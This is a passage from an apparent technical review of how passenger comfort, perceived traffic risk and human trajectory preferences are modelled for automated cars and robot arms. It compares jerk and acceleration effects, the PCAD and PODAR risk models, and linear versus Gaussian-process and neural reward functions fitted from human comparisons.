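In a passage that de Winkel and colleagues quote, ISO notes that a vibration that is unacceptable in one situation may be "pleasant or exhilarating" in another. Context can therefore reverse the sign of acceleration's effect on comfort, so no single weight on acceleration can be right for both situations, whatever filter or average is used.

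### Jerk and duration

The small negative weight on jerk is hard to interpret because jerk and duration changed together. A sine pulse with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J lasts

T = 2π·A/J

At 1.1 m/s², a pulse with a jerk of 8 m/s³ lasts 0.86 seconds, and one with a jerk of 15 m/s³ lasts 0.46 seconds, so participants who seemed to prefer more jerk may have preferred a shorter pulse. Some said afterwards that the sharpest pulses were too brief to bother them, while others found a stronger kick more uncomfortable.

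Duration may also explain why 20 of the 23 participants found triangular pulses more comfortable. A triangular pulse with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J lasts 4·A/J, which is 36% shorter than a sine pulse with the same peaks. The longest pulses caused the most discomfort per unit of peak acceleration. One sentence in the paper's abstract gives the opposite effect of duration, but the results do not support it. For a given pulse shape, duration is proportional to A/J, which the model's weighted sum of acceleration and jerk can only approximate.

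The range of pulses was also limited. The platform could travel only about half a metre either side of its centre, so it could not produce strong accelerations that build up slowly. The longest pulse lasted about 2.5 seconds, whereas braking from 50 km/h at 1.5 m/s² takes about 9 seconds. The researchers also left out the near-instant changes in acceleration that occur in abrupt braking, and they do not rule out that higher jerk would make those more uncomfortable.

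Jerk is also hard to measure consistently. It is the rate of change of acceleration, so small errors in the recorded acceleration become large errors in jerk, and researchers smooth the recordings to remove them. In a Swedish rail study that de Winkel and colleagues review, comfort limits for jerk were 0.6 m/s³ or less with one set of filters and 1.18 m/s³ with another. A weight on jerk from one study therefore may not apply to a car that filters its signals differently.

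### Rides with a view of the road

Participants in the eyes-closed experiment said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, gave 24 people a full view of the road in a moving simulator that reproduced about six miles of a real British route. Three automated controllers drove the passengers, who rated their comfort on each of 24 road sections from −5 to +5. The researchers described 23 of these sections by eight features, such as the largest sideways acceleration, and fitted a linear model with the same weights for everyone.

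An increase of one standard deviation in sideways acceleration lowered comfort by 0.93 points. The same increase in lengthwise jerk, which comes from speeding up and slowing down, raised comfort by 0.34. Lengthwise acceleration had no clear effect, probably because the route had many bends but no sudden braking. The data therefore can't show whether passengers mind hard braking.

The eight features explained only 11% of the variation in comfort. Allowing each person and each controller a different average rating raised the figure to 47%. Some of that gain comes from people who rate everything higher or lower, but the differences between controllers suggest that the features missed some qualities of driving. The 0.75 from the pulse experiment isn't directly comparable, because it comes from models with separate weights for each person and from movements that differed in only a few ways.

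Those separate averages also make the positive weight on jerk harder to interpret. One controller, trained by machine learning, looked only one second ahead and changed speed often, which may have made it feel jerky. *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) reports that people found it less comfortable than two controllers that replayed recordings of human drivers. In the model, the controller's average rating accounts for that difference, so the weight on jerk mostly reflects differences between road sections under the same controller.

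Peng and colleagues also compared each automated ride with the passenger's own driving on the same route. Comfort fell as the car's speed and lengthwise jerk differed more from the passenger's own. Comfort may therefore depend on the gap between a car's jerk and the jerk a passenger is used to, although features of this kind explained only 4% of the variation.

Jerk had the opposite effect in a simulator study, *Investigating comfort-oriented optimization of eco-driving cruising strategy* (Xue, Ballo and colleagues, 2025). Eight people rode in an electric car that saved energy by repeatedly speeding up and coasting. At each cruising speed, the researchers kept the accelerator opening the same and changed only how quickly it opened and closed, so higher jerk no longer came with a brief push, as it had in the pulse experiment. On average, participants noticed the jerk at about 0.4 m/s³, found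 it annoying at 0.8 and rejected the ride at 2.1. These limits hardly changed between 50 and 130 km/h.

The first two limits agree with values from earlier research, including tests in real cars, but the procedure may have contributed to this agreement. Each search for a limit started at a value from that literature and moved in steps of 0.1 m/s³. The search also raised the jerk whenever a participant did not object and lowered it whenever they did, which works only if more jerk is worse. Even so, eight people who preferred higher jerk would be unlikely to have produced such consistent limits. Xue and colleagues suggest that repetition made the jerk harder to tolerate, which could partly explain why 2 m/s³ was nearly unbearable in their study but unremarkable in a single pulse.

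The sign of the weight on jerk thus depends on what else changes with jerk. At a fixed peak acceleration, more jerk can mean a shorter push or a long push that starts more sharply, and passengers seem to react differently to the two. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*, by Guo, Kedia and colleagues, describes braking trials that record duration as well as acceleration and jerk, the data an analyst would need to separate the two cases.

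In real cars, gentle braking causes little discomfort for a model to explain. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 36 people rode around a test track in an automated Volkswagen Golf. The car braked in one of three ways, with peak decelerations of 1.0 or 1.5 m/s² and jerks between 0.3 and 1.0 m/s³. Average comfort exceeded 6 out of 7 for all three, with no statistically significant differences. When people ranked the rides, they put a two-stage profile with a peak of 1.0 m/s² first more often than a similar one with a peak of 1.5 m/s². The 1.5 m/s² profile also had a higher jerk in its second stage, so the ranking can't separate the effect of peak deceleration from that of jerk.

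Ratings this close to the top of the scale flatten any relation with acceleration, so a weight fitted to them would be too small for harder braking. Ratings still differed by situation, averaging 6.6 for braking for a stop sign and 6.3 to 6.4 for bends and a speed-limit sign.

Context had a clearer effect when braking was harder. *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) reports a test-track study in which 41 passengers rode in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². The passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. At a blind intersection, the braking rate affected comfort more than the presence of an approaching car did.

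The boundaries from the pulse experiment would put all braking above about 2.0 m/s² in the "terrible" category, including the 2.5 m/s² that these passengers favoured. The passengers may have preferred 2.5 m/s² to the other two rates without finding it comfortable, and it lies outside the range of the pulses. The passengers on the track could also see why the car was braking, and their ratings may have included relief at avoiding a collision.

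A comfort rating can reflect both psychological ease and physical sensation. For *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (2026), Peng, Öztürk and colleagues interviewed 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute ride around Delft in a van with a hidden driver. They found that passengers could be psychologically at ease and physically uncomfortable at the same time. They also point out that many studies ask about comfort without defining it. Participants in two such studies may rate different things, so the studies can find different weights for the same acceleration.

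## Perceived risk in traffic

Perceived risk, the danger that a driver or passenger feels, depends mostly on where other vehicles are and how fast they are approaching, whereas discomfort in a car seat depends mostly on how the car itself moves. *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) reports that planning software for automated cars most often accounts for safety with a single feature, the distance to surrounding obstacles and road users. People in simulator and video studies respond strongly to distance, but their ratings don't change linearly with it, and the same distance can feel safe or alarming depending on direction and closing speed.

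### From positions and speeds to a risk score

A common way to combine distance and speed is

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car that is 50 m behind another and 8.33 m/s faster would hit it after 6 seconds if neither changed speed. If the gap is steady or growing, the time to collision is infinite.

He and colleagues compared four models that use other information as well. The simplest is a moment-by-moment version of their regression for merging cars:

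risk = C0 + C1·ln(gap) + C2·a

where a is the acceleration of the car ahead, negative when it brakes. Like the original, it is linear in ln(gap). Fitted to ratings of merging cars, C1 is −3.70 and C2 is −0.36. Halving the gap then adds 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and braking at 8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² adds 2.2. The regression covers only a car directly ahead in the same lane.

The driver's risk field (the driving risk field mentioned earlier) also covers obstacles to the side. For a point x metres ahead and y metres to the side of a car on a straight road,

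risk = severity × s·(x − v·t)² × exp(−y² / 2σ²)

where v is the car's speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, s is a scaling constant and σ is the width of the field. The squared term shrinks to zero at the distance v·t, and the last term is a bell curve across the road. When He and colleagues fitted the field to drivers avoiding obstacles, σ stayed close to 1.1 m at every distance. A point 2 m to the side then carries about a fifth of the risk of a point straight ahead. Because the terms multiply, x and y interact: a metre of sideways clearance removes more risk near the car than far from it.

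A related model, the perceived probabilistic driving risk field, multiplies the energy of a possible crash by the driver's estimate of its probability.

He and colleagues' own model, PCAD (potential collision avoidance difficulty), scores how large a change of velocity a driver would need to avoid a collision:

1. Adjust both vehicles' velocities for their current acceleration, and add a margin towards each other in case either does something unexpected.
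2. Check for a collision course, which exists when the other vehicle gets closer while staying at the same bearing.
3. Find all the velocities that would take the driver's own car off that course, and measure how far the current velocity is from the nearest one.
4. Multiply the result by a power of the car's own speed, since a faster crash is worse.

In symbols,

risk = |v_safe − v_perceived| × (v / v_ref)^α

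Velocity has a direction, so the driver can brake, steer or do both. The car that is 50 m behind another and 8.33 m/s faster has 6 seconds to avoid a collision. Without the margin and the speed term, braking would require a change of 8.33 m/s, but steering would require only 0.3 m/s if both cars are 1.8 m wide, because drifting sideways at that speed for 6 seconds clears the other car. The difficulty is therefore 0.3 m/s. For a car straight ahead, this score is roughly the car's width divided by the time to collision.

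Chen and colleagues' model, PODAR (potential damage risk), was not part of that comparison. It predicts where the vehicles will be at each moment over the next few seconds, imagines a crash at that moment, and discounts the damage according to how far off the crash is in time and space:

risk = the largest value, over all moments t up to T, of k·G·e^(−A·t)·e^(−B·d)

Here d is the distance between the two vehicles' outlines at time t. The damage G grows with the square of a speed that combines 70% of the closing speed with 30% of the two vehicles' speeds added together. Each driver has four parameters: the prediction horizon T, the damage scale k, and the discount rates A for time and B for distance. Taking logarithms gives

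ln(risk) = ln(k·G) − A·t − B·d

At whichever moment produces the largest value, the logarithm of PODAR's risk is therefore a weighted sum of time and distance.

### Two simulator datasets

He and colleagues tested their four models on ratings from two driving simulators. In the merging study, 25 participants supervised an automated car on a motorway while other cars merged in front of it and braked. The merging distance and braking varied across 18 events, and the comparison uses 414 of the participants' ratings.

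In the obstacle study, eight participants drove at 25 m/s on a straight road until one of 77 stationary obstacles suddenly appeared, up to 175 m ahead and usually to one side. They rated how much steering they thought they needed, using any non-negative number. The comparison uses 2,496 of these events.

The table gives the adjusted R-squared for the average rating of each kind of event, and the root mean square error for individual ratings. He et al. rescaled both ratings and predictions to run from 0 to 10.

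| Model | Merging: R-squared | Merging: error | Obstacles: R-squared | Obstacles: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Regression | 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Probabilistic risk field | 0.90 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 3.34 |
| Driver's risk field | 0.67 | 2.58 | 0.90 | 2.17 |

On the merging data, the regression matched PCAD's R-squared and had the smallest error of the four models, with only three weights and about one sixteen-thousandth of PCAD's computing time. It failed on the obstacles because of feature misspecification. It had no feature for sideways position, so it assigned no risk to the 70 of 77 obstacles that were not directly ahead. The driver's risk field had that feature and did best on the obstacles, but it does not account for the braking of other cars and had the lowest R-squared on the merging events.

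PCAD had the advantage of working in both settings, even with parameters fitted to the other one. With parameters fitted to the obstacle data, it still reached an R-squared of 0.79 on the merging data, while the R-squared of the driver's risk field fell to zero. The regression still ranked the merging events well, with an R-squared of 0.88, but its error rose to 7.72 because its constant was far too high.

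He and colleagues conclude that perceived risk rises nonlinearly as other vehicles come closer and that it has both a forward and a sideways component. The regression's failure on the obstacles is good evidence for the sideways component. The evidence for nonlinearity is less direct, because none of the four models was linear in raw distance. For the obstacles, participants judged how much steering they needed. This is close to what PCAD calculates, so the data suit PCAD particularly well, but they may reveal less about fear.

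Chen and colleagues' fits to data from the same obstacle study support the curve. They fitted PODAR separately to each of the eight drivers. For each obstacle, the objective signal was the largest steering angle in the first second, averaged over four trials, and the subjective signal was the single spoken number. The average R-squared was 0.93 for steering and 0.88 for the spoken numbers, with a low of 0.70 for one driver's numbers. Steering may fit better partly because averaging over trials removes noise. Chen and colleagues did not test the models on held-out obstacles, although a model with four parameters has limited room to overfit 77 data points.

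Most drivers' steering response to an obstacle 1 m to the side of the car's path was less than 40% of their response to one in the path, and at 2 m less than 20%. A linear decline of 60% in the first metre would reach zero before 2 m. Chen and colleagues also report that a version of the driver's risk field with 47 parameters per driver had R-squared values between 0.69 and 0.98, depending on the signal and direction.

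### Ratings of 105 motorway events

The simulator studies had few participants. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reading minds on the road*, collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched videos of an automated car on a motorway. The 105 events covered four scenarios: a car ahead braked hard, a car merged in front and then braked, a neighbouring car moved across, or the automated car itself merged into traffic. The researchers cut each event into six-second clips, and after each clip participants rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10.

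One rating per clip doesn't show how perceived risk rose and fell during the clip. To infer this, the researchers assumed that each scripted manoeuvre, such as the start of braking, triggers a response that rises quickly and fades slowly. They took the shape of this response from the merging simulator study, then adjusted its size until the peak in each clip matched that clip's rating.

They checked the method on nine events from that simulator study, in which 25 participants squeezed a pressure sensor to show risk continuously. The inferred curves had a mean error of 0.29 on the 0 to 10 scale and a mean rank correlation of 0.72 with the sensor curves. This is weaker support than it appears. In the PCAD comparison, He and colleagues declined to validate timing with the same sensor data because participants squeezed in a fixed pattern whatever the risk at that moment. The inferred movement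 within each clip depends on the sensor, though the clip ratings don't.

Of the factors the researchers varied, distance had the largest effect on ratings in every scenario. After allowing for the other factors, it accounted for 32% of the variation when the car ahead braked, 17% when a car merged in front, 14% when the automated car merged and 5% when a neighbouring car moved across. Cruising speed accounted for at most about 2% and braking strength for less than 1%. This is partly because distances in the first three scenarios varied fivefold, from 5 to 25 m, while speeds varied only from 80 to 120 km/h.

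The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the inferred risk from 36 features. On held-out events, its mean error was 0.51, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driver's risk field. The network has about a million parameters, while PCAD has seven. PCAD also lacks a constant term, so it predicts little risk in calm traffic, which people still rated at around 2. In many of the hard-braking events, PCAD's predictions rose and fell with the inferred risk but were too low or too high throughout. The comparison didn't include a linear model of the 36 features, so it doesn't show how much nonlinear effects and interactions improve on a weighted sum.

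The researchers used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features, to see which features most influenced the network's predictions. The gap ahead mattered in every scenario except aborted lane changes. When the other car braked, the automated car's speed and the urgency of avoiding a collision mattered most. When the automated car merged, the distances to cars ahead and alongside mattered most. When a neighbouring car moved across, its unpredictable sideways movement was one of the main features.

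The balance also changed within events. At a medium level of risk, features of immediate conflict, such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash, accounted for 43% of the total Shapley value while risk was stable and 58% while it was rising. As risk fell, distance and speed regained some of their share. He et al. interpret this as people changing which cues they use. But a linear model with fixed weights would show a similar shift, because a feature's Shapley value in such a model is its weight times its deviation from its average. When closing speed is unusually high, its share grows even if its weight stays the same. The shift is therefore consistent with people using cues differently in different contexts, but doesn't establish that they do.

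### Does time to collision remove the curve?

The regression's fitted constants show why distance alone is not enough to predict perceived risk. The version fitted to merging cars predicts a risk of 0.9 for a car 25 m ahead that brakes at 2 m/s², while the version fitted to obstacles predicts about 8.9 for a stationary obstacle at the same distance. The weight on ln(gap) is almost the same in both versions (−3.70 and −3.68), so nearly all the difference comes from the constant. The obstacle is only one second away, whereas a merging car moving at a speed similar to the driver's is much further away in time. The two risk scales aren't strictly comparable, because He and colleagues rescaled each dataset separately.

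Time to collision would distinguish these two cases, but the curve would still be nonlinear. Suppose a car closes on another at a steady 8 m/s. The last column below gives the rating from the original regression before adding its terms for braking and the driver.

| Gap | Time to collision | 1 / time to collision | Regression's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 3 s | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 12 m | 1.5 s | 0.67 | 3.2 |
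| 6 m | 0.75 s | 1.33 | 5.0 |

At a fixed closing speed, time to collision is proportional to distance. In a model linear in time to collision, the first halving of the gap would have twice the effect of the second, whereas in the regression both have the same effect. Using the logarithm of time to collision keeps the regression's curve and adds closing speed. With the inverse, the second halving has twice the effect of the first. The merging data don't show which curve is right, since the regression and PCAD, which is closer to the inverse, fitted the averages equally well.

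Neither time to collision nor its inverse captures perceived risk when one car follows another at the same speed. The time to collision is then infinite and its inverse is zero, whether the gap is 5 m or 100 m, but people perceive more risk when the gap is small. In the clip study, one clip of steady close following had an inferred risk of 5.4 throughout, slightly above the 5.1 peak of a clip in which the car ahead braked.

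PCAD handles this case through its margin for unexpected moves. For a car straight ahead, and leaving out the speed term, its score is roughly

width × (closing speed + margin) / gap

which equals the width times 1/(time to collision), plus the width times the margin times 1/gap. At a given speed, then, PCAD itself is close to a weighted sum of two features for a car in the same lane. The margin matters a great deal. Without it, PCAD's R-squared on the merging data fell from 0.90 to 0.58. Well-chosen features can therefore remove most of the curvature straight ahead, but a vehicle to the side still needs a feature for whether the paths will cross.

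### Differences between drivers

Despite an R-squared of 0.90 for average ratings, errors for individuals are large. In He and colleagues' comparison, even the best models missed individual ratings by about 2.2 points out of 10. Some of that error comes from drivers rating inconsistently, and some from drivers disagreeing with each other. Their original regression accounts for disagreement only by changing the constant. It adds 0.47 points for women and subtracts 0.038 points for each year with a licence, but gives the gap the same weight for every driver.

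Chen and colleagues' fits suggest that the weights also differ between drivers. One driver hardly steered in response to obstacles more than a metre from the car's path, while two others reacted to obstacles much further out. At some clearances, the fitted discount for distance differed between drivers by about 50 percentage points for steering and 70 for the spoken numbers.

Suppose two hypothetical drivers have B = 0.5 and B = 2.5 in PODAR. At a clearance of 0.8 m, the first feels 67% of the full danger and the second feels 14%. A single model that predicts the average, 40%, is wrong by about 27 points for both. It correctly predicts that each driver feels safer with more room, but it incorrectly estimates how much time or speed each would give up for that room, which is the information a planner needs.

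In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*, Yang, Huang and Hu (2025) tested separate models for groups of similar drivers. Forty-two volunteers watched about 24 minutes of real driving footage on three screens and rated risk from 0 to 4. The models' inputs included the car's own motion and PODAR scores for the front, rear and sides. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a case from a given risk level above one from another level, so guessing scores 0.5.

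Two linear classifiers scored 0.59 and 0.63, even though PODAR had already made their features nonlinear. The best neural network, which also used the preceding moments and the interaction between the car and its surroundings, scored 0.895. Splitting the drivers into four groups by gender, age, experience and driving style raised the linear classifiers' scores by about 0.04, to 0.64 and 0.67, and the network's to 0.949. Using one set of weights for all drivers therefore explains only a small part of the linear models' low scores. The network's lead may be inflated, because all the volunteers watched the same footage, sampled ten times a second, and Yang and colleagues do not report preventing neighbouring frames from being split between the training and test data.

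The large clip study provides little evidence about such differences, because its screening favoured agreement. For each event, the researchers discarded a participant's ratings if their correlation with the group average was below 0.3. The 2,164 participants rated 84 clips each, and this step removed around 22% of the roughly 182,000 ratings. Some participants whose ratings were discarded were probably not paying attention, but others may have found different moments frightening.

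## Preferences between car and robot-arm trajectories

A planner for a car or a robot arm chooses between trajectories, which are whole movements with a position and speed at every moment. To make those choices suit people, researchers either show someone two trajectories and ask which is better, or record a trajectory that a person produced. An algorithm then fits a reward function to the answers or recordings. For years that function was usually a weighted sum of hand-picked features. In two studies from 2020 and 2021, more flexible reward functions predicted real people's choices better than the weighted sum did. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from curvature in the reward function.

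### Typical features and how researchers fit the weights

Katz and colleagues asked people to compare trajectories in a simple simulator, where another car moves into the middle lane. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fitted weights to recordings of real traffic on US Highway 101. Together, the two studies used most of the standard driving features.

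| Aim | Feature | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to a target speed | −(v − 1)², where 1 is the maximum speed | Katz and colleagues |
| Point along the road | sine of the heading, highest at 90° | Katz and colleagues |
| Stay clear of the other car | −exp(−(7x² + 3y²)) | Katz and colleagues |
| Travel fast | v | Huang and colleagues |
| Ride comfortably | size of the acceleration and of the lengthwise jerk | Huang and colleagues |
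| Keep a gap | exp(−time headway), to the cars in front and behind | Huang and colleagues |

Here v is speed, and x and y are the sideways and lengthwise distances between the two cars. A reward that is linear in these features is nonlinear in speed and position, because several features are curved and the one for keeping clear of the other car includes an interaction between x and y. The designer chooses the form of each feature in advance, and the data determine only the weights.

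Katz and colleagues learned the weights from comparisons in a loop:

1. Treat all weights in an allowed range as equally plausible.
2. Pick two sets of weights that are both plausible but very different, and compute the best trajectory under each.
3. Ask the person which of the two trajectories they prefer.
4. Multiply the plausibility of every set of weights by the probability that the logistic rule gives to the person's answer, and return to step 2.

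Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible before the person answers, and the answer they give has a probability of 0.8 under the first set and 0.3 under the second. The first set then becomes 73% plausible, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) is about 0.73. Other methods pick the question expected to provide the most information, but this can produce absurd trajectories. In one example, the person had to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and one that left the road and began driving backwards.

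Demonstrations call for a different calculation, because the person has picked one trajectory out of all the possible ones. The usual method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, gives each candidate trajectory the probability

P = exp(w·Φ) / (sum of exp(w·Φ) over all candidates)

where Φ is the list of features added up along the trajectory. With only two candidates, this is the logistic rule again. For each 5-second stretch of driving, Huang and colleagues generated about 30 candidates by combining different final speeds with staying in the lane or changing to a neighbouring one. The algorithm compares the driver's feature totals with the average for the candidates, counting each candidate in proportion to its probability. If the driver's trajectory had less jerk than that average, the weight on jerk becomes more negative. The adjustments continue until the two sets of totals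 nearly match.

Huang and colleagues fitted separate weights to each of 100 drivers and measured the distance between predicted and actual positions after 5 seconds. The average error was 2.07 m, compared with 2.68 m when all drivers shared one set of weights and 4.50 m for a standard rule-based traffic model. These figures overstate the linear reward's accuracy. The researchers counted the closest of its three most probable trajectories but allowed the traffic model only one. They also cut each drive of 50 to 70 seconds into fifty 5-second pieces, which must overlap, and chose 15 at random for testing. Most test pieces therefore shared several seconds with the training data, which may explain part of the advantage of personal weights.

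In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided that overlap by testing on separate drives. They modelled 270 drives through roundabouts using squared speed error, acceleration and jerk. On 60 held-out drives, one set of weights missed the real trajectory by an average of 9.91 m. Three sets, one for each group of similar drives, reduced the error to 8.67 m. Combining the weights of the 19 most similar training drives reduced it to 6.46 m, although they reported 19 because it worked best. The gain could come from differences between drivers or between situations, since the method based the weights on the car's recent motion.

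### A feature for courtesy

None of the features in the table records what a manoeuvre does to other drivers. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, added one that does. They worked with costs, so lower is better, and defined the new feature as

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

If a car cuts in and the driver behind has to brake, the courtesy cost is how much higher that driver's cost is than it would have been without the car. The researchers considered three alternatives for comparison: the car is absent, it does everything it can to help the other driver, or it carries on as before. If the other driver ends up better off than in the alternative, the courtesy cost is zero.

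The study fitted the weights to 100 left lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California and tested them on another 53. On the held-out lane changes, trajectories planned with the courtesy feature were closer to the human drivers' trajectories than those planned without it, and they left larger gaps for the driver behind. Adding the feature also greatly changed the other weights.

| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
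|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Squared speed error | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not included | 98,900 |

From the first column to the second, the weight on speed error fell about a hundredfold and the weight on jerk rose by about as much, even though the researchers fitted both columns to the same lane changes. As a description of drivers, the first column would suggest that they care intensely about speed and little about smoothness, and the second would suggest the opposite. The researchers give no margins of error, and some of the shift may be chance, because demonstrations often don't determine the weights precisely. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) explain that people may underemphasise a feature when they demonstrate a task, or the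 training situations may not cover it, which leaves the learned reward ambiguous.

Huang and colleagues measured the benefit of a similar feature, the total braking that a car forces on others. Removing it raised the prediction error from 2.07 to 2.20 m with personal weights, and from 2.68 to 3.41 m with shared weights. In both studies the reward remained a weighted sum, but the added feature required computation that a weighted sum cannot do. The car has to predict how other drivers will respond, and for the courtesy version it also has to estimate what they want.

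Sun and colleagues caution that a cost learned this way describes how people drive, which may not be what a car should optimise.

### Rewards with a flexible shape

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) kept hand-picked features but dropped the weighted sum. They modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, which assumes little more than that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Each time a person chooses between two trajectories, the estimated reward rises around the preferred one and falls around the rejected one, with a smaller effect on less similar trajectories. The estimated reward can therefore have peaks and valleys anywhere. The Gaussian process also provides a measure of uncertainty, which the algorithm uses to choose the next comparison.

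The researchers first tried the method on simulated users in two tasks, driving near another car and knocking a falling capsule into a basket. When the simulated users had a reward with squared terms, the Gaussian process predicted their choices better than a linear model did. When the reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process could match it. These simulations show what each model can learn, but not what people's preferences look like, because the researchers wrote the preferences themselves.

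Ten people then taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave each target a different score from 2 to 9 without telling the robot. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, which were all the robot could vary. A linear score is a weighted sum of these features, so it is highest at the edge of their range and can never favour a target in the middle.

After 15 comparisons per person for each model, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out choices and the linear model 62%. Each person answered only five test questions, so these percentages correspond to about 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. Participants also watched each model's predicted best shot and rated it from 1 to 9. The Gaussian process's shots averaged 6.9 and the linear model's 3.4.

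A Gaussian process trained on randomly chosen comparisons also predicted only 62% of the choices, although its best shot earned a rating of 5.1. With so few answers, the more flexible model predicted better only when the algorithm also chose its questions well. The task also guaranteed that the linear model would fail whenever someone's favourite target was in the middle. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a linear reward could represent any ranking of the targets if it had more features, such as the distance to each target. The experiment shows how badly misspecified a reward can be when it uses only two reasonable features, but it reveals little about what people like in a robot's movements because the scores for the golf targets were arbitrary.

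Katz and colleagues came closer to measuring ordinary preferences. They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare trajectories on the simulated road. They kept the hand-coded features and added one computed by a small neural network from the car's sideways position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The algorithm learned the shape of this feature and its weight together. Each driver answered 100 comparisons chosen by the loop described above. The researchers used 70 of these to train the network and 30 to select the best versions. All the drivers then answered the same 75 test questions.

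The learned feature raised held-out accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The remaining driver already had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features alone, and other drivers whose accuracy was already high tended to gain little. The weighted sum of hand-coded features was therefore close to adequate for some drivers but missed a good deal of what others preferred.

The hand-coded heading feature missed part of one driver's preferences. It used the sine of the car's heading, which is almost flat near its peak at 90° (straight ahead), so a car 10° off course still scores 0.98 out of 1, and the penalty keeps growing until the car faces backwards. The feature learned for this driver instead peaked sharply at 90° and quickly dropped to its minimum. The driver apparently objected to small deviations but didn't much mind which way the car pointed once it was well off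 course.

Despite its flexibility, the network learned the same reward for being ahead of the other car as for being behind it, because its inputs included the distance between the cars but not which one was in front. When the researchers added an input for whether the lengthwise gap was growing or shrinking, the learned reward showed that the same driver preferred being in front. Because the network combined all its inputs, the results also don't show how much of its benefit came from curved responses to single inputs and how much from interactions between inputs.

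Adding the learned feature also made the planner's best trajectories vary from driver to driver. With the hand-coded features alone, they had been almost identical for 14 of the drivers, even though those drivers' answers had differed. The new trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the driver for whom accuracy had not improved, so a flexible reward can also produce unsafe behaviour when training fails.

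### Linear rewards in newer studies

Neural networks have since become a standard choice for rewards learned from comparisons, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses one. The weighted sum is still used in combination with them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* models each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features, but an algorithm learns those features from many people's answers, so a designer doesn't have to choose them.

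Newer experiments often can't test whether people's own preferences are linear. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, scripted users score each movement by weighting three nonlinear features. *CRED* (2026) tested real participants, but the researchers told them what to prefer, such as a robot arm that avoids passing over electronics. The researchers then compared the learned reward with a linear one they had written to match those instructions. High accuracy in such a study shows that the algorithm can recover a weighted sum from people's answers when they are asked to express one.

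*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) provides a better test because it uses drivers' own choices. The researchers recorded ten pairs of people driving small vehicles side by side and fitted a linear cost function. On pairs left out of the fitting, the function ranked the driver's real choice above about 90% of the alternatives on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the researchers changed several weights before using them in a planner. They had fitted the function to single moments, so it missed problems that build up over a run, such as two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or spinning in place.

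### When context changes importance

The weights in all these rewards stay the same across situations and vary at most between people. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wanted a robot arm to adapt to its surroundings without learning a new reward each time. In their example, a stove's heat changes how much the arm's distance from the stove matters, but not the person's preference for safety.

They represent this with calibrated features. An ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, goes into a small neural network along with the full state of the scene, and the network returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted values:

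reward = w1·φ1′ + w2·φ2′ + …

The weights stay fixed and express how the person trades one concern against another.

To train each network, the researchers show a person two states of the robot and ask which one better respects a single feature, given the context, or whether the two are equal. For example, a robot holding an empty mug near a laptop respects laptop distance better than one holding a full mug near it. If the stove is off in both states, the answer for stove distance is "equal", however close the arm is. Someone in a hurry and someone cautious can give the same answers because they don't have to weigh one feature against another. When a person's priorities change, the researchers can therefore reuse the calibrated features and collect new answers only to relearn the weights.

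In simulations, a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil past a hot stove and other hazards. The algorithm first received 100 answers about each feature that depended on context, then learned new rewards from a handful of ordinary preferences. With five preferences, it ordered 80% of held-out pairs correctly when the arm carried a block and only stove distance depended on context. The best competing method, a neural network trained on one or more other rewards, ordered 65% correctly. The lead shrank to between 4 and 9 percentage points when all three features depended on context. The researchers defined the simulated users' preferences as weighted sums of calibrated features, so these results show how quickly the algorithm learns but don't test whether real preferences have that form.

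Twelve people then taught the arm how far to stay from a person when holding utensils of different sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove at different heat levels. Each answered 100 questions per feature. They inspected pictures of the original feature, which ignored context, and of what the algorithm had learned from their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated how well each version captured their preference on a scale from 4 to 28. The original feature averaged 12.3, and the versions calibrated with 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7.

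People clearly preferred a feature that took context into account, though the researchers had asked them beforehand to describe how context should matter. The study did not measure how well the calibrated features predicted new choices. Participants also rated each feature on its own, so the study can't show whether a weighted sum of calibrated features matches what people want overall.

### When context reverses a preference

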